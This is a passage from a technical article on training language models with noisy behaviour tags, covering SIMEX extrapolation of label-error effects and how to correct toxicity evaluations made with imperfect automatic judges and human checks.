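The quadratic is very accurate for the image generators, including the CIFAR-100 generator, which had learned its labels far from perfectly. This is good evidence that SIMEX can work despite imperfect learning, at least when the classes are equally common and the errors are random.

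SIMEX estimates only about half of the damage in the leakage experiment, the only one of the three with language models. The first few wrong answers did more harm than later ones, so the curve again bends most at error rates below the one already in the labels, where adding noise can't provide data. A developer with 5% contamination would have estimated a gain of about 4 points from clean labels, when the actual gain was about 7.

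### When the added noise has the wrong pattern

SIMEX assumes that the extra errors resemble the existing ones. In the dialect example, where false alarms were far more common in the dialect, a developer who knew only the overall rates would flip tags without regard to dialect. The results for a perfect learner, with quadratic curves, would be:

| | Dialect under the good tag | Dialect under the bad tag |
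|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.6% | 34% |
| SIMEX with overall error rates | 7.3% | 54% |
| SIMEX with separate rates for the dialect | 9.7% | 33% |
| Correct labels | 10% | 10% |

With fewer errors, the dialect's share under the bad tag would be much lower. Extrapolation suggests it would be higher, because random flips spread the dialect more evenly between the tags. Using separate flip rates corrects the estimate for the good tag but hardly changes the one for the bad tag, because only 2% of the passages are toxic and the curve again bends at error rates too low to observe.

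SIMEX is also harder to apply to models with several tags. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that statisticians have done little work on SIMEX with errors in several variables at once, and found no ready-made version for a study of pregnancy weight gain with up to 18 error-prone predictors. SteerLM's seven scores would raise the same problem. A labeller that overrates a response's helpfulness may well overrate its quality too, so the added noise would have to reproduce the correlation between those errors.

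### Label flips in a study of reasoning

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, carried out the noise-adding half of SIMEX for another purpose. They studied which behaviours in a model's written reasoning go with correct answers. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. For each behaviour, the team calculated the *lift*, which is the share of correct answers when the behaviour is present minus the share when it is absent. To see whether labelling errors could change the ranking of behaviours by lift, they flipped a share of the labels at random and recalculated, 1,000 times at each noise level. The table shows three of the behaviours in the text-only models.

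| Labels flipped | Confidence calibration | Knowledge alignment | Evidence citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.491 |
| 5% | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.392 |
| 10% | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.317 |
| 20% | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.206 |

Confidence calibration means the model sounds as certain as its reasoning justifies, and knowledge alignment means it uses the right facts or methods for the subject. Evidence citation means it bases its claims on details in the question.

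The formula for the control range, multiplied by the original lift, predicts these figures almost exactly. Flipping 20% of the labels removes 40% of the lift for confidence calibration, which GPT-4o marked in 53% of the texts, and 58% of the lift for evidence citation, which it marked in 82%. Random errors can therefore change the ranking of behaviours that differ in how common they are. The main ranking mostly holds, and Nyandwi and colleagues describe it as stable, but the top two behaviours swap places when 5% of the labels are flipped.

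The team did not extrapolate back, and doing so would have been a mistake. In a manual check of 720 labels for six behaviours, people agreed with GPT-4o 95.1% of the time. If the other 4.9% were random errors, SIMEX with an exponential curve would raise the lift of confidence calibration from 0.80 to 0.88. But the same assumption implies that models answer correctly 104% of the time when they show this behaviour, which is impossible.

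Too few of the texts marked as well calibrated have wrong answers for the labelling errors to be random. With 5% random false alarms, about 4% of these texts should have wrong answers, but only 0.4% do. GPT-4o may have been unusually accurate on this behaviour, but more likely its errors depended on whether the answer was correct, because the team gave it the right answer along with each text. It marked confidence calibration in 85% of the texts with correct answers and in 0.6% of those with wrong ones. Yet a model that reasons weakly, expresses low confidence and then gets the answer wrong is well calibrated by the team's definition, and such cases presumably make up more than 0.6% of the texts with wrong answers.

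Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the label reflects more than the final answer, because GPT-4o marked the behaviour in only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was not. This is a reasonable defence, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, and it could see the same answer when it did so.

If labelling errors depend on whether an answer is correct, SIMEX can move an estimate further from the truth while keeping it within the possible range. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 texts have correct answers, and that a behaviour is present in 420 of those and in 120 of the others. Its true lift is 0.39. A judge who knows which answers are correct wrongly marks the behaviour as present in 60 of the correct texts and misses it in 60 of the incorrect ones, which raises the lift to 0.63. The judge is right 88% of the time, and a statistician who treats the other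 12% as random errors will raise the lift further, to 0.83. The same could happen with a conditioned model if the labeller had seen something related to the outcome, such as the source of a passage or a user's rating.

### The cost of repeating the training

SIMEX requires a new fit for every round of noise. The 2024 simulations in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* used fairly typical settings for a statistical study, with 100 rounds at each of four noise levels, for 400 extra fits. The table gives rough training times on one GPU, assuming about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It excludes the time needed to test the models.

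| What the developer refits | Two extra fits | 400 extra fits |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from 800 stored pairs | seconds at most | minutes at most |
| 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 2.5 million tokens | 9 minutes | 29 hours |
| 124-million-parameter model, pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens | 3.4 hours | 4 weeks |
| 8-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens | 67,000 hours | 13 million hours |

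The third row is about the size of Korbak and colleagues' experiment, so a repeat of that study could include SIMEX without much compute. A developer wouldn't need 400 fits, because the effects of individual random flips mostly average out over millions of tags. But two models trained on the same tags can still differ, and extrapolation magnifies the difference, so a few repeats at each noise level would be sensible.

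Two extra pretraining runs of the largest model would triple its training cost, just to estimate the value of better labels. That money would usually be better spent on improving the labels. The developer could instead run SIMEX on a small model, but would have to assume that label errors affect the large model in the same way.

### Extrapolating the model itself

The extra training produces an estimate and several models that are worse than the original. Extrapolating the models' weights as well may not work, because weights from separate training runs don't correspond one to one, so a trend in a single weight may mean nothing.

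Even much simpler models can go wrong in this way. *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) tested SIMEX on the lasso, a form of regression that is useful because it sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. An uncorrected fit had 5 nonzero coefficients, but the extrapolated one had 174 because SIMEX extrapolated each coefficient separately.

Another option is to extrapolate the predictions. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) describes a version of SIMEX that does this separately at each point of a fitted curve. One could do the same with language models by running all three trained models at every step and extrapolating each token's probability. This triples the computation needed to generate text and may produce negative probabilities. The correction would also be weakest where it is most needed. In the 1% collection, after the aggressive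 opening phrase from the earlier example, the three models would assign toxic text probabilities of 52%, 67% and 75% under the good tag. Quadratic extrapolation gives 28%, but a model trained on correct labels would give 0%.

A steering vector avoids these problems because it is an average. If a labeller swaps a random 10% of the pairs, each extra round of swaps multiplies the vector's expected length by 0.8 without changing its direction. The developer can calculate this without simulation and extrapolate every number in the vector. A quadratic multiplies the vector the developer started with by 1.24, and an exponential multiplies it by 1.25, which restores its full length. The developer can use the corrected vector straight away.

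But SIMEX then only rescales the vector, which the developer could do from the error rate alone. Rescaling also can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

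## Testing the finished model with an imperfect judge

A developer tests how well a conditioned model follows its tags by generating text under each tag and counting how many outputs show the behaviour. There are usually too many outputs to read, so another program, the *judge*, does most of the counting. Judges make mistakes, as labellers do. The model seems easier to control than it is if the judge and the labeller make the same mistakes, and harder if their mistakes are unrelated.

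### When the labeller is also the judge

In the collection that is 1% toxic, which the labeller tagged with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only 15% of the text under the bad tag is toxic. A perfect learner's outputs under that tag resemble the passages that the labeller flagged. If the same labeller judges the learner's outputs, it flags all of those under the bad tag, including the harmless 85%, and none of those under the good tag.

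The table compares this with other judges. The three imperfect judges all have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on ordinary text, so checking each one separately against human labels would not distinguish them.

| Judge | Flagged under the bad tag | Flagged under the good tag | Measured control range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 15.4% | 0.11% | 0.15 |
| The labeller itself | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
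| Repeats the labeller's verdict on a random half of outputs | 59% | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| Errs independently of the labeller | 18.1% | 5.1% | 0.13 |

Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label their training text and to score their samples. The fall in the samples' average toxicity score is good evidence that the model learned to use the good token. It probably also means that the model wrote less blatant abuse, which a toxicity classifier should recognise fairly well. But it can't show how much toxicity remained, because Detoxify would have missed the same kinds of insult in the samples as in the training text.

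The team also tested the models on prompts designed to provoke bad outputs, and scored the responses the same way. Shared errors could hide even more bad outputs on these prompts. With a prompt that makes toxic text 90% likely, the good tag in the earlier example still leaves 49% of outputs toxic. The labeller would flag none of them, because a perfect learner writes only the kinds of toxic text that the labeller misses.

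Detoxify scored the training text one sentence at a time, but it scored each of the model's samples as a whole. The samples averaged 0.0011, about twice the maximum score of 0.00056 that a sentence could have and still get the good token. Two or three strongly toxic samples among the 4,096 would explain the difference, and the longer text might too. The team also sampled at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which probably made toxic outputs even rarer.

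Researchers still use Detoxify as a judge, for instance in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026). Shared errors become a problem when the same classifier, or a similar one, has also labelled the training text.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *Preference Leakage*, using models that had written the training data rather than labelled it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the copies. The score measures how much a judge favours the copy trained on its own answers. The score would be 28% if that judge gave the copy 64% of wins and the rival judge gave it 36%.

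The scores averaged 24% and 28% for the two smaller models when GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, and 16% and 22% when Llama and Gemini were. They were close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because those two models have similar preferences. The bias was largest in the smallest models the team trained.

### Reporting a second classifier

Some researchers have long reported results from a second classifier alongside those from the one used for control. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) used one classifier to steer text towards positive or negative sentiment. That classifier found the requested sentiment in 94–96% of outputs, but an external one found it in only 65–69%, where guessing would score 50%. The method's lead over a rival was more than 20 percentage points with the first classifier, but only about 8 with the external one.

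In another task, the team rewrote sentences so that characters acted more decisively. When a classifier guided the rewriting, 97% of the results passed that classifier and 69% passed a test based on a list of decisive verbs. When the list guided the rewriting, 86% passed the verb-list test but only 23% passed the classifier.

Control can fail completely even when a model's internal classifiers indicate success. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) adjusted a model's internal control code until the model's own classifiers, which scored only the code, detected the requested attributes. External classifiers found those attributes in the resulting text 41–47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance (42.5%).

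### Automatic scores and human ratings

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. The study reduced a 1.4-billion-parameter model's toxicity by filtering its training data, its outputs or both, and by steering it with a classifier. Average human ratings improved along with the automatic scores. But after the strongest interventions, human raters considered most of the outputs with high automatic scores harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

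Some of this would happen even if the judge's error rates never changed, because false alarms make up a larger share of the score as detoxification removes toxic outputs. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 15% of flags are correct when 1% of outputs are toxic, but only 1.9% are correct when 0.106% of outputs are toxic, which is the rate under the good tag in the 1% collection.

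The automatic scores also suggested that the filtered model responded more toxically to prompts in African American English. At least one of 25 responses scored as toxic for 22% of those prompts, compared with 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for both, although with only 100 samples per dialect they could have missed a moderate difference.

A judge can also overstate an improvement by passing broken text. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited models to stop them from answering harmful requests. Many responses that an automatic judge would count as safe were only repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Stronger edits often lowered measured toxicity while increasing repetition. A test of tags should therefore count broken outputs separately.

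Changing the type of judge can reveal some of these problems. In *DSCD* (2025), a detoxification method got lower scores from GPT-4o than from a smaller RoBERTa classifier, which the paper says reacted to particular words rather than to meaning. But using more judges doesn't always help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict.

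### Correcting for independent errors

Even a good judge makes some errors of its own. The best toxicity detector in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.72 against human labels. If the judge's errors depend only on an output's true behaviour, then

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same under both tags, so it disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

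measured control range = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true control range

With the same judge, the 1% collection's control range of 0.15 is therefore measured as 0.13, and the half-toxic collection's 0.85 as 0.72. The judge's errors always remove the same proportion of the range, whereas the labeller's errors remove a larger proportion when the behaviour is rare.

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same one that removes the effect of a human checker's mistakes:

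true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested it on contests between chatbots in which people had voted for the better answer. They estimated a judge's error rates from 10% of the votes and used those rates to correct its verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots they studied. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives the formula for language-model judges.

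The correction works poorly for rare behaviours. Under the good tag in the 1% collection, the judge flags 5.1% of samples as toxic when the true share is 0.106%, so nearly all the flags are false alarms. With 4,096 samples, as in Korbak and colleagues' test, the corrected estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, so as far as the developer can tell, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.9%. Without a tag the rate is 1%, so the developer usually couldn't show that the good tag had reduced toxicity.

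That calculation also assumes that the developer knows the judge's specificity exactly. If they estimate it from 1,000 harmless outputs, the standard error rises to 0.9 points, and generating more samples hardly reduces it. An error of 0.1 points in the specificity changes the corrected rate by 0.12 points, which is more than the rate itself.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a measured specificity of 96.8%, or a false positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the judge found similarity in fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gave a negative rate, which the researchers set to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, so the correction also gave zero. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

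### Different error rates under each tag

A judge's error rates can vary with the model that wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Qwen ahead by 12 and 13 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased Qwen's apparent lead to 22 and 33 points. The judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and correcting as if the error rates were equal amplified the effect of that difference.

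The same thing could happen with two tags. The harmless outputs under the bad tag resemble passages that the labeller mistook for toxic ones, and another judge may misjudge them too. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% under the good tag but only 80% under the bad tag. It then flags 31% of outputs under the bad tag. If developers correct this figure assuming 95% specificity for both tags, they get a toxic share of 30%, twice the true value. They should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each tag.

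### Human checks of the outputs

Once people have read a random sample of the outputs under a tag, the developer can estimate the true rate without assuming how the judge's errors are distributed. The judge's agreement with people on an earlier test is a poor substitute for this sample. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that, in studies with simulated survey participants, only human data combined with a statistical adjustment can support a formal guarantee.

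Prediction-powered inference combines the human checks with the judge's verdicts on all the outputs. In a version called PPI++, which Fiedler describes,

estimated rate = human rate in the checked outputs + *λ* × (judge's rate in all outputs − judge's rate in the checked outputs)

If the checked outputs happen to include more flagged ones than usual, the second part lowers the estimate. The weight *λ* is larger when the judge is more informative. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, so it does not fully correct for a very poor judge.

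Under the bad tag in the 1% collection, the best weight is about 0.75. If people check 400 of 4,096 outputs, the toxic share estimated from their verdicts alone has a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding the judge reduces this to 1.2 points, the same reduction as having people check about 540 more outputs. Under the good tag, the best weight is only 0.02, so the judge adds almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than using the same number of human checks alone. For this judge, even with unlimited outputs to score, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 8% and 87%.

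The judge can still help under the good tag by choosing which outputs people read. It flags about 208 of the 4,096 outputs, and about 4 of those are really toxic. If people read all 208, they can discard the judge's false alarms. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by the judge's sensitivity, then by 4,096, estimates the toxic share with a standard error of about 0.05 points. That is one-eighth the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen correction and about the same as that from reading every output. Welbl and colleagues similarly gave raters extra outputs with high automatic scores, then weighted the ratings to compensate.

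This shortcut still depends on the judge's sensitivity, which may be much lower under the good tag than elsewhere. Toxic outputs under that tag resemble passages the labeller missed, and a similar judge will miss many of them too, so people should also read a random sample of unflagged outputs. If they find nothing toxic in 3,000, the toxic share among the unflagged outputs is probably below 0.1%. If the judge's sensitivity really is 90%, the chance of finding none is about 71%.

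### A test protocol

The following steps combine these checks. They are a proposal based on the calculations above, and nobody seems to have tested them together.

1. Generate outputs from the same prompts with the good tag, the bad tag and no tag. The untagged outputs show how much the good tag achieves. Sample at temperature 1 to compare the results with the predicted rates, then repeat the test with the settings that users will have.
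2. Use ordinary prompts in roughly the proportions expected in practice, and a separate set of difficult prompts. Report the two sets separately, because a few hostile prompts can produce most of the toxic outputs.
3. Divide the results by dialect, language and topic, using the groups for which the labeller's error rates are known.
4. Score every output with the labeller and with a judge of a different kind. Give the labeller passages of the same length as it scored in training, and count broken text separately.
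5. Have people read a random sample of outputs for each tag without seeing the tag or the automatic scores. Under the good tag, they should also read everything that either program flagged.
6. Compare the human results with the toxic shares that the training data's contamination predicts.

The labeller is useful in step 4 because it shares the errors in the training labels. If the model has learned the tags perfectly, the labeller will flag all outputs under the bad tag and none under the good tag, however poor the labels are. Its measured control range therefore shows how well the model learned the tags. If flagged and unflagged outputs are as contaminated as flagged and unflagged training passages,

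true control range = control range measured by the labeller × (1 − contamination of the bad tag − contamination of the good tag)

The last factor is the control range of a perfect learner. The table shows three possible results for the 1% collection, with the bad tag's figure first in each pair.

| Labeller flags | People find toxic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 15% and 0.11% | The model learned the tags, and label errors explain the weak control |
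| 53% and 2.9% | 8% and 0.55% | The model follows the tags only about half the time, and the labels contain errors too |
| 100% and 0% | 15% and 0.55% | The model learned the tags, but the labeller misses more toxic text in the outputs than it did in the checked sample |

The last two models are equally toxic under the good tag but need different fixes. The model that follows its tags half the time needs training that makes it rely on them more. The other has already learned its tags, so more training on the same labels won't help. Its developer should find out whether the test prompts were more hostile than the training text or whether the labeller missed more toxic text than the original checks found.
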